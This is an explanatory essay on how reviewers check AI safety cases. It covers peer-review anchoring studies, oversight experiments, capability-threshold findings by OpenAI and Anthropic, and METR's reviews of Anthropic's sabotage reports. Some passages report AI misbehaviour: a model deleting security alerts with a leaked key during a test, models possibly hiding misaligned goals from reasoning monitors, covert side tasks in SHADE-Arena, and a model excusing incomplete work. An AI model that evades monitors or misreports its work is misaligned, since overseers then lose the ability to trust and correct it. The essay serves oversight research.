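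Academic peer review is closer to safety review than experiments with bags of chips are. At computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, its authors reply in a rebuttal, and the reviewers may then change their scores, though most don't. The figures below for the two oldest conferences come from *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023), those for ICLR from *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025), and those for EMNLP from *From peer review nuances to best practices* (Lu, 2026).

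| Conference | Share of reviews whose overall score changed |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% |
| ACL 2018 | 13% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 25% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 29.7% |

Most of the EMNLP score changes were half a point, the smallest step on the scale. Lu found that about two-thirds of those half-point changes crossed a boundary that could affect the recommendation.

Many rebuttals may deserve no change in score, so such figures are very weak evidence that reviewers don't listen, although authors often treat them as proof. To find out whether reviewers anchor on a first impression, Liu and colleagues needed to know what score a reviewer would have given without it, so they ran a randomised trial with 108 computer science PhD students and PhDs.

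Everyone reviewed the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops. Its main result was an animated graph. Half the participants saw the animation, in which the tool improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63. The other half saw only a frozen first frame, in which the rating rose from 2.21 to 2.23. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a display fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. The experimenter blamed the display so that reviewers couldn't hold the problem against the paper's authors, as they might have done with a real mistake. Participants believed the study was about animated figures.

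The frozen graph lowered the first scores. Those who saw it gave the paper an average of 5.52 out of 10, compared with 6.04 from those who saw the animation from the start. After seeing the animation, they raised their average to 5.91. Their average score for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions rose from 1.91 out of 4 to 2.39, slightly above the other group's 2.35. Neither revised score differed significantly from the comparison group's, so Liu and colleagues found no evidence of anchoring.

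Only 15 of the 54 people who could revise changed their overall score. So a group can keep most of its scores and still end up about where it should be. A low rate of change at a real conference is therefore weak evidence of anchoring.

The trial does not rule out anchoring, because the scores varied more than Liu and colleagues had expected. A rough calculation from their published variances puts the gap remaining after revision between –0.4 and 0.7 points. The original gap was 0.5, so the overall scores are compatible with both perfect revision and almost none. Among the 26 participants who said they were unsure of their review, the revised scores averaged 5.62 and the comparison scores 6.15. This difference suggests anchoring, but each group had only 13 people. The trial also left out the other reviewers and the paper's authors, and a real reviewer might not want to back down in front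 of them.

Conference reviewers face those social pressures, but the records of their scores don't come from randomised experiments. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 10,728 scores and lowered only 640, and the average rose from 4.78 to 5.15. With so lopsided a pattern, reviewers could have predicted that scores would rise on average. They may start out too harsh, or give in to authors who argue with them. Some authors may also have improved their papers, in which case the later score applies to a revised paper.

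Kargaran and colleagues found that the best predictors of a changed score were the reviewer's own first score and the scores of the other reviewers. A reviewer who had scored a paper low when others had scored it high was the most likely to raise that score. Disagreement between reviewers shrank by 9–10% overall, and by almost half for the papers that ICLR 2025 chose for talks. Replies that gave evidence were associated with raised scores, and vague replies with unchanged ones, although these links were weaker. These findings do not show what caused the changes. Reviewers may have moved towards their colleagues out of conformity, or because disagreement from several competent people is a good reason to reconsider.

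Changes also cluster in the same papers. A typical ICLR paper had four reviews. If each review had a 25% chance of changing, independently of the others, about 68% of papers would have had at least one change. *Paper Copilot* (2025), an analysis of conference data, found that 54.8% did. A strong rebuttal would produce this clustering, and so would reviewers who follow one another.

Reviewers can also improve their reasons without changing the score. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) includes the results of a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system gave reviewers private comments on their reviews. Of those who received comments, 27% updated their review, about 17 percentage points more than among those who received none. The AI feedback had little effect on final scores and no significant effect on acceptance rates. The comments were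 about vague wording, misunderstandings and rudeness, and a reviewer can fix most of those without thinking any better of the paper, so the steady scores aren't a sign of stubbornness.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people check an AI system's answers. They were studying scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

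An earlier experiment had given grounds for optimism. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* (2026). On factual questions, people who got the answer right had taken 4.5 turns on average, while those who got it wrong had taken 5.6. Some participants may therefore have simply answered when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

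Recchia and colleagues therefore chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. For each question, they gave an answer and a probability, discussed the question with a chatbot and then gave a new probability. The chatbot had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the experimenters asked it directly. Half the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers. Half knew that they could win a bonus if their way of questioning the chatbot proved useful.

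Participants started at 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and finished at 71%. Accepting the chatbot's answer every time would have scored 75%. Participants who had not seen arguments for both sides scored 69%, significantly below the chatbot, while those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly below it. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved, and the bonus had no detectable effect.

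Reading both arguments made participants more accurate on the questions that the chatbot had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. Participants who had read both arguments also moved less towards the chatbot's answer in general, and since the chatbot was usually right, their probabilities were less accurate overall.

Participants in all groups moved less towards the chatbot's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't deferring blindly. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the chatbot's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant had caught the chatbot contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had given the right answer this time.

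The first study allowed about seven minutes a question and no outside sources. The second was much closer to a real review. In it, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a probability, read an answer written by the AI model GPT-4, gave another probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. They knew that the answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; in fact, 75% were right. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

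The lists didn't help. Participants with a list were right 73% of the time and those without one 74%, again no better than accepting every answer. In the first wave of 67 people, those with a list did slightly but significantly worse, at 72% against 74%. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who received $15 for every correct answer and explicit permission to take longer, though few used the extra time. The problem was partly the quality of the lists. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

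More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer and, when they found nothing, took that as confirmation. One who had checked a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Searching for a mistake and finding none can justify more confidence. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, by mistake, for 5% of right ones. Someone who starts out 75% confident in an answer should rise to 80% after finding nothing, which will happen with most wrong answers, and fall to 33% after finding a contradiction. Averaged over wrong answers, confidence should drop from 75% to about 66%. In the study it rose, so bad luck in searching is not enough to explain the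 result. Participants seem to have overestimated how likely they were to find a mistake if there was one.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, which is plausible but not proven. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the 48 questions, and the internet may mislead people on those questions too. To isolate the effect of seeing GPT-4's answer first, the experimenters would have needed to randomly assign some people to do the research without it. They recruited ten people to work without any AI, but not by random assignment. These ten answered 73% of the questions correctly, the same as the people who had AI help. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%.

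### From freelancers to expert teams

None of these experiments tested reviewers of AI safety cases. Recchia and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied such biases even in AI oversight more broadly, and warn that the confirmation bias they saw may not carry over to expert judges or better checking methods.

Expert teams have advantages over the freelancers. An evaluator who has run many hacking tests may see at once that a model had the wrong tools, whereas a freelancer who doesn't know surgery can't tell which web page matters. An expert team can also run a new test, which is far more likely to expose a mistake than another search. But more time helps only if reviewers spend it on checks that could count against their verdict. The freelancers' results suggest that a reviewer could spend three weeks reading documents that would look much the same whether or not the model was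 dangerous, and still become more confident.

Like the freelancers, reviewers of safety cases normally know the conclusion before they begin to check it. If they have found earlier models from the same developer harmless, they may expect the developer's conclusion to be right, as the freelancers expected GPT-4 to be. Arguments for the opposite conclusion might help them notice when it is wrong, and the first study by Recchia and colleagues offers some support for that.

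The effect of working in a team is less clear. Colleagues can catch one another's mistakes, but they can also settle on the first opinion anyone voices. Reviewers may also find a signed public verdict harder to withdraw than a private score. Liu and colleagues deliberately left such pressures out of their trial, so even a much larger version of it would not measure them.

Researchers could adapt that trial for safety cases. One group of reviewers would see faulty test results for a model and give a verdict, then learn of the fault and see the corrected results. The other group would see only the corrected results. Finding enough reviewers would be difficult, since the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case had six. If scores varied as much as those in the peer-review trial, each group would need about 450 people for an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference on a ten-point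 scale.

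## Deciding whether a capability threshold has been reached

A developer's own reviewers can rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, conclude that they cannot rule it out, or find that the model has reached it. The second finding covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose that Ruth's company requires 95% confidence either to rule a threshold out or to declare it reached. Ruth put the chance that Kestrel could take over a company network at 11.6% after the news about the poor tools, and at 70% after the outside team's success. The company's finding would be "cannot rule out" both times, so outsiders would see no change.

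An inconclusive finding can still lead to stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 that its policy required them if a model had reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer to show that stronger safeguards are unnecessary.

Reviewers who have ruled out a capability threshold can seldom conclude from tests alone that the model has reached it. Most tests are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them probably can't do that task. If the model passes, reviewers lose their reason for ruling the threshold out, but they still don't know whether the model has reached it. To conclude that it has, they need other evidence, ideally a demonstration of the dangerous ability.

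### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Every model before Claude Opus 4 launched under ASL-2. Anthropic had determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, but warned that near-future models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company therefore prepared the ASL-3 safeguards in advance. They included filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mostly to prevent theft of the model.

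Opus 4 launched with these safeguards although Anthropic had not determined that it needed them. The new evidence came from internal tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. This result was a good reason to stop relying on the old rule-out, but it did not show that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, because it compared the model with its predecessors rather than with the threshold itself.

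Anthropic planned to keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Although it could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed this threshold, on the same day it ruled out the next one, so the model did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

### OpenAI's cyber findings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a voluntary policy, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The policy requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to use.

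In late 2025, OpenAI found that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, but it expected models to reach it soon. It found that the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, also fell short. OpenAI changed its finding on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI studied past attacks that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced vulnerabilities, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a passing threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first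 model to pass all three tests.

OpenAI called this result necessary but not sufficient for reaching the High threshold. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule that out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, writing on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

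On one of the three tests, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor. The table shows the results of the other two tests, along with those from Irregular, an outside security lab.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range: attacks on practice networks | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
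| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |

OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was its test of consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex gained only three percentage points on that test. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is about three extra successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. The Cyber Range result is much stronger. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. One of the 12 required it to take apart an unfamiliar program, which earlier models had managed only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

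Other evidence suggested that the model might not have reached the threshold. The practice networks had no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in another of Irregular's tests, which requires a model to plan and run an attack in several stages. Deciding what counted as a success also took judgement. In one scenario the model set off alarms, found a leaked key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the leak, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure, although keys leak in real networks too. The evidence was mixed, so "cannot rule out" was a fair description.

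OpenAI assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it described as preliminary. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

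A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra met this definition, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes some of the evidence.

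Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, an undercutting defeater that could have made the score worthless. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and found and used two zero-days while doing so. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

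These demonstrations show something very close to the dangerous ability, so they could support a conclusion of "reached" when the February tests could not. Reviewers still had to make a judgement, because the definition requires "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples involve one hardened browser and one hardened operating system.

Better evidence replaced the August finding after only 25 days. The February finding had not been replaced by September, when OpenAI still described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "treated as" High. Once safeguards are in place, a developer has less reason to run the tests that would settle whether a model has reached the threshold. A finding that a model had reached the threshold did not rule out its release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, alongside its *Safety overview* (2026), after judging the model's safeguards sufficient.

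### A survey of 16 employees

When Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Anthropic had designed automated tests to rule this out, but it reported in the model's system card that the tests were now saturated or nearly saturated, meaning the model scored too well for them to be useful.

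One task was to make a small model train faster on ordinary processors. The passing mark was a fourfold speedup, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 34-fold speedup. On a collection of tasks based on Anthropic's own research, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the capability threshold, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. It fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, where it passed 66% of the complex tests and needed 90%. But Anthropic no longer considered the main set of tests useful for ruling out the capability threshold, and discontinued it.

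Opus 4.6's high scores did not show that it could replace a researcher, because the tasks were much shorter than the work a researcher does. The conclusion that it had not reached the threshold therefore rested mainly on staff impressions of its work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

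The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in the respondent's field within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought it likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those five. It said several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with a "yes", such as doubts that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or estimates that it made them only slightly more productive. According to the company, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card therefore reported that none of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could do the job, now or with near-future improvements.

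That was not quite accurate. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered whether the model fell short of the threshold, and that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested it would be accurate to say that one participant had not directly answered and the other fifteen had put the chance below 50%. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, leaves out this criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

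METR's other criticisms of the survey remained, and it rated two of them as significant. The lowest answer was far too broad, since someone who saw no chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have chosen it, as would someone who saw a 45% chance. Sixteen such answers can't show that a risk is very low. METR also doubted that employees could judge the question accurately. Its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of such surveys, and it was especially sceptical of people's estimates of what a model they had barely used might do with the best tools.

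METR rated the small sample, the framing and the follow-up as minor issues. Employees read in the survey's title and opening line that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. That wording could anchor people on a low estimate. Employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "<1% chance".

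In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey after its usual methods failed, but agreed that the model could be released under ASL-3 and thought other companies' systems were worse. The survey also mattered less than it might have, because a model past the threshold would have needed only ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written argument about the risk of sabotage. Anthropic had promised to write this argument for any model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to depend on such subjective judgements, and it published the document on 10 February. Anthropic therefore judged the threshold "ruled out" but applied the safeguards required for "cannot rule out".

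OpenAI faced the same problem in the same month. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed tests that OpenAI had used to rule out High capability, so OpenAI stopped ruling it out. Anthropic still concluded that its model had not reached the threshold, and found other evidence for this. That can be legitimate, because passing an easy test doesn't prove a dangerous ability, but the new evidence then has to be enough on its own to rule the ability out. METR did not think this survey was enough, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere.

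### Why one-sided checking biases a count

The follow-up could have distorted the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in five is mistaken among both the five people who answered "yes" in the survey and the eleven who answered "no", and that a second conversation always brings out what the person really thinks.

If the company rechecks everyone, it can expect one of the five "yes" answers to become a "no" and 2.2 of the eleven "no" answers to become a "yes", for an expected total of 6.2 "yes" answers. If it rechecks only the five "yes" answers, the expected total is 4, which is 2.2 too low even though every correction is honest. This is a larger error than if it had rechecked nobody, which would have left the total at 5, or 1.2 too low.

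The bias comes from mistaken "no" answers, which nobody checked, and more than twice as many people answered "no" as "yes". Checking only the "yes" answers can still help, but if one in five of them is mistaken, it beats no checking only when fewer than 1 in 22 "no" answers are mistaken.

Anthropic had a specific reason to doubt some of the "yes" answers. If all five were mistakes, contacting those people brought the count closer to the truth, unless three or more of the eleven "no" answers were also mistaken. But a more accurate count doesn't support the claim that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job. If each "no" had a one-in-five chance of being a mistake, the chance that all eleven were right would be about 9%.

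The same check could have turned up odd answers among the eleven. Respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ran from 30% to 700%, and a "no" from someone near the top of that range would also have warranted a follow-up question. Some of the eleven might have changed their minds if asked to reflect, as some of the five did. Sending all 16 the same clarified question would have taken eleven more messages.

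A reviewer who expects to find that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold will be puzzled by a "yes" but not by a "no", and will naturally ask about the "yes". This is a form of confirmation bias, and it can occur even when the reviewer is acting in good faith.

### Clarifying a threshold or moving it

Anthropic told some respondents, in effect, that they had misunderstood the threshold. Developers also reword thresholds for everyone. If the wording is ambiguous, reviewers must decide what it means, and they will often notice the ambiguity only when a model comes close to the threshold. They then risk choosing whichever interpretation preserves their current verdict.

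A change to a threshold is a clarification only if the reason for it would hold whatever the latest model had scored. Outsiders, who can't observe motives, can check whether the stated reason is about the danger or the difficulty of complying, and whether the change makes the threshold harder to reach just as a model approaches it. Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy are a good test of this distinction because the company publishes a log of them with its reasons.

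The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing. It explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3 safeguards at the levels it had first considered. Anthropic openly moved the threshold, but its reason concerned the danger itself, so others could dispute it on its merits.

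Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 is a harder case. Obsolete pointed out that Opus 4 launched under ASL-3 without the detailed "warning sign" tests for the next level that the company had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company noted that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a log that dates the decision to drop the commitment to March 2025. The stated reason was that thresholds do not naturally group into levels, so defining the tests for a whole level in advance would add needless complexity. That may be true, but the company dropped the commitment less than two months before the Opus 4 launch, when it would have applied. Obsolete accepted that a safety plan should change with new information, but wanted companies to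 distinguish clarifying details from going back on a commitment.

The precautionary finding complicated this dispute. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one the company was treating as if it had. If Opus 4 had not officially reached the level, perhaps Anthropic had not technically broken its promise. A developer can therefore get credit for caution while avoiding duties that only a finding of "reached" would trigger. Policies can prevent this by having a finding of "cannot rule out" trigger the same duties.

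In May 2025, a little over a week before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. The capability threshold did not change, but the security requirements that applied once a model reached it became easier to meet.

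Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic still promises to delay its work when a strong argument for safety is missing, but only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead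 in developing highly capable models.

Critics saw the new policy as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions, and that the safety levels had been meant to bind Anthropic even when keeping its word became hard. Under the new policy, the company both promises a strong argument and decides what counts as one, so nothing stops it from releasing a model. thezvi had some sympathy with the claim that nobody knows yet where all the red lines should be, but thought it a bad sign if a company could not state any. thezvi's objection that cyber operations had disappeared from the policy is weaker than it looks, because the Opus 4.6 system card, published before the rewrite, noted that the policy had never set a formal cyber threshold.

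Version 3.0 went beyond clarification, and Anthropic called it a "comprehensive rewrite". It is less clear whether the rewrite preserved a conclusion that would otherwise have changed. It replaced the threshold that the staff survey had addressed, two weeks after Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling that threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult. In version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is reached if models could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress. That is a much higher bar than replacing one junior researcher. However, the duty to argue that a model won't commit sabotage remains, and it now applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, even if those models could not replace a researcher.

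Anthropic has since reworded the acceleration part of the threshold twice. In April 2026 it specified that the speed of AI progress itself had to double, rather than the productivity of researchers. It called the changes in that version mostly clarifications, but conceded that this one was partly substantive. In July it decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold by only keeping progress from slowing. Suppose that progress has been running at 10 points a year on some scale and would now have slowed to 5 without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might simply continue.

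Both reasons are about the danger and would make sense whatever the latest model could do. Both times, Anthropic also chose the reading that is harder to reach, in months when its models were taking over more of its research. Readers could judge such changes more easily if a developer also published its finding on its newest model under the old wording each time it reworded a threshold.

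## Outside reviews that kept the verdict but changed its grounds

METR accepted the conclusion Anthropic drew from a staff survey, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace a researcher, but it did not accept the survey as proof. In all three reviews of Anthropic's reports that it wrote between October 2025 and the spring of 2026, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low but disputed some of the reasons. The reviews covered the pilot report on sabotage (harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that make a later catastrophe more likely), the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and the part of the February 2026 risk report about automated research.

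Anthropic revised its reports while METR was reviewing them. METR recorded how its objections changed between versions, so outsiders can see which grounds for its verdict changed while the verdict stayed the same.

### Three ratings for each claim

METR rated the major claims in each report on adequacy of information, analytical rigor and agreement. Adequacy of information depends on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled. Analytical rigor depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong it was. Agreement depends on whether the claim was "strongly supported by evidence in this report or from other sources". Because the evidence can come from other sources, METR can agree with a claim that Anthropic has argued for badly.

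By this scheme, the company's May case for Heron was adequate on information, because it described its ten tests in full, but poor on reasoning, because the practice networks were broken. Ruth could still agree with the claim because of the outside team's results.

METR also graded each objection as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about some claim but doesn't change that conclusion, and a critical issue probably does affect it. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reports.

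The table shows how many issues METR listed in the first and last versions of each review. METR reported the figures for the pilot, and the rest are counts of the issues in its lists.

| Report under review | Minor issues | Significant issues |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 17, then 9 | 6, then 3 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 15, then 9 | 8, then 6 |
| Automated research | 4, then 3 | 5, then 4 |

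### Why the objections disappeared

Anthropic gave METR a draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025, and the two went back and forth for about two months. The total number of issues fell by roughly half, although some in the final review were new.

One exchange between METR and Anthropic weakened the safety argument for Opus 4. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading that reasoning. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic replied that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. METR cited this pressure in one of its three remaining significant issues, that Opus 4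 might hide misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) by keeping them out of its written reasoning. METR kept its verdict because experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities still made serious sabotage unlikely.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers but did not endorse all of their concerns. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting.

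For Opus 4.6, METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the version of 11 February, identifies three minor issues that METR withdrew because of what Anthropic told it privately:

- Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why, and Anthropic gave it some information about the cause.
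- METR had suggested checking whether the model reasons openly about cheating when it faces an impossible task. Anthropic replied that it generally does.
- Anthropic had published no score for a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testers would miss it, because it thought the elicitation had been too weak. It told METR that the score was low.

Private correspondence also led METR to downgrade a significant issue to a minor one. Anthropic had used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, no task scored above 18 out of 100, but the scan failed on a small minority of tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had failed on 4% of them and that people had done a basic check of those tasks, which seemed no more worrying than the others.

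These are legitimate reasons for METR to drop an objection, but the public didn't receive the same information. A reader who shared METR's doubt about the refusals, for example, has no new evidence about their cause and can only take METR's word that the explanation was good enough.

METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic responded with a revised report on 3 March. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) no longer lists two significant issues, six minor ones, and one of the three that private correspondence had already resolved. One significant issue was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, although misaligned goals could also arise earlier in training. The other was that Anthropic had not specified in testable form which abilities a model would need for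 sabotage. Several minor issues concerned claims that Anthropic had not explained, such as that a small amount of poisoned training data would not easily outweigh ordinary data.

METR changed only one of its agreement ratings as a result, moving from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that any model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals that it pursues consistently.

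METR had noticed that Opus 4.6 often made excuses for incomplete work, for example by calling a problem "unlikely to affect core functionality". In its updated review, METR no longer raises this as an objection to the argument in Anthropic's report, but still lists it among the model's clearly misaligned behaviours.

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR dropped two issues before Anthropic had corrected either. It assumed that Anthropic would fix its count of the survey answers and would use the survey's word, "modest", for the improvements that employees were asked to imagine. On those assumptions, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence.

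In the updated review, METR was therefore judging a document that was not yet public. It published the original review with the updated one, recommended that people read the original, and promised another update if the public report differed in a way that affected its opinions. METR (2026) gave the same advice about its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. If METR had published only the later versions, readers would have seen fewer of the faults it had found in Anthropic's work.

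### A flaw that counted both ways

Anthropic also told METR privately that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a set of tests, had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6's true performance was probably lower than reported. In these tests, a model does an ordinary job while trying to complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, and had called the result concerning.

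METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, and slightly more inclined to expect undetected flaws in the report's other experiments.

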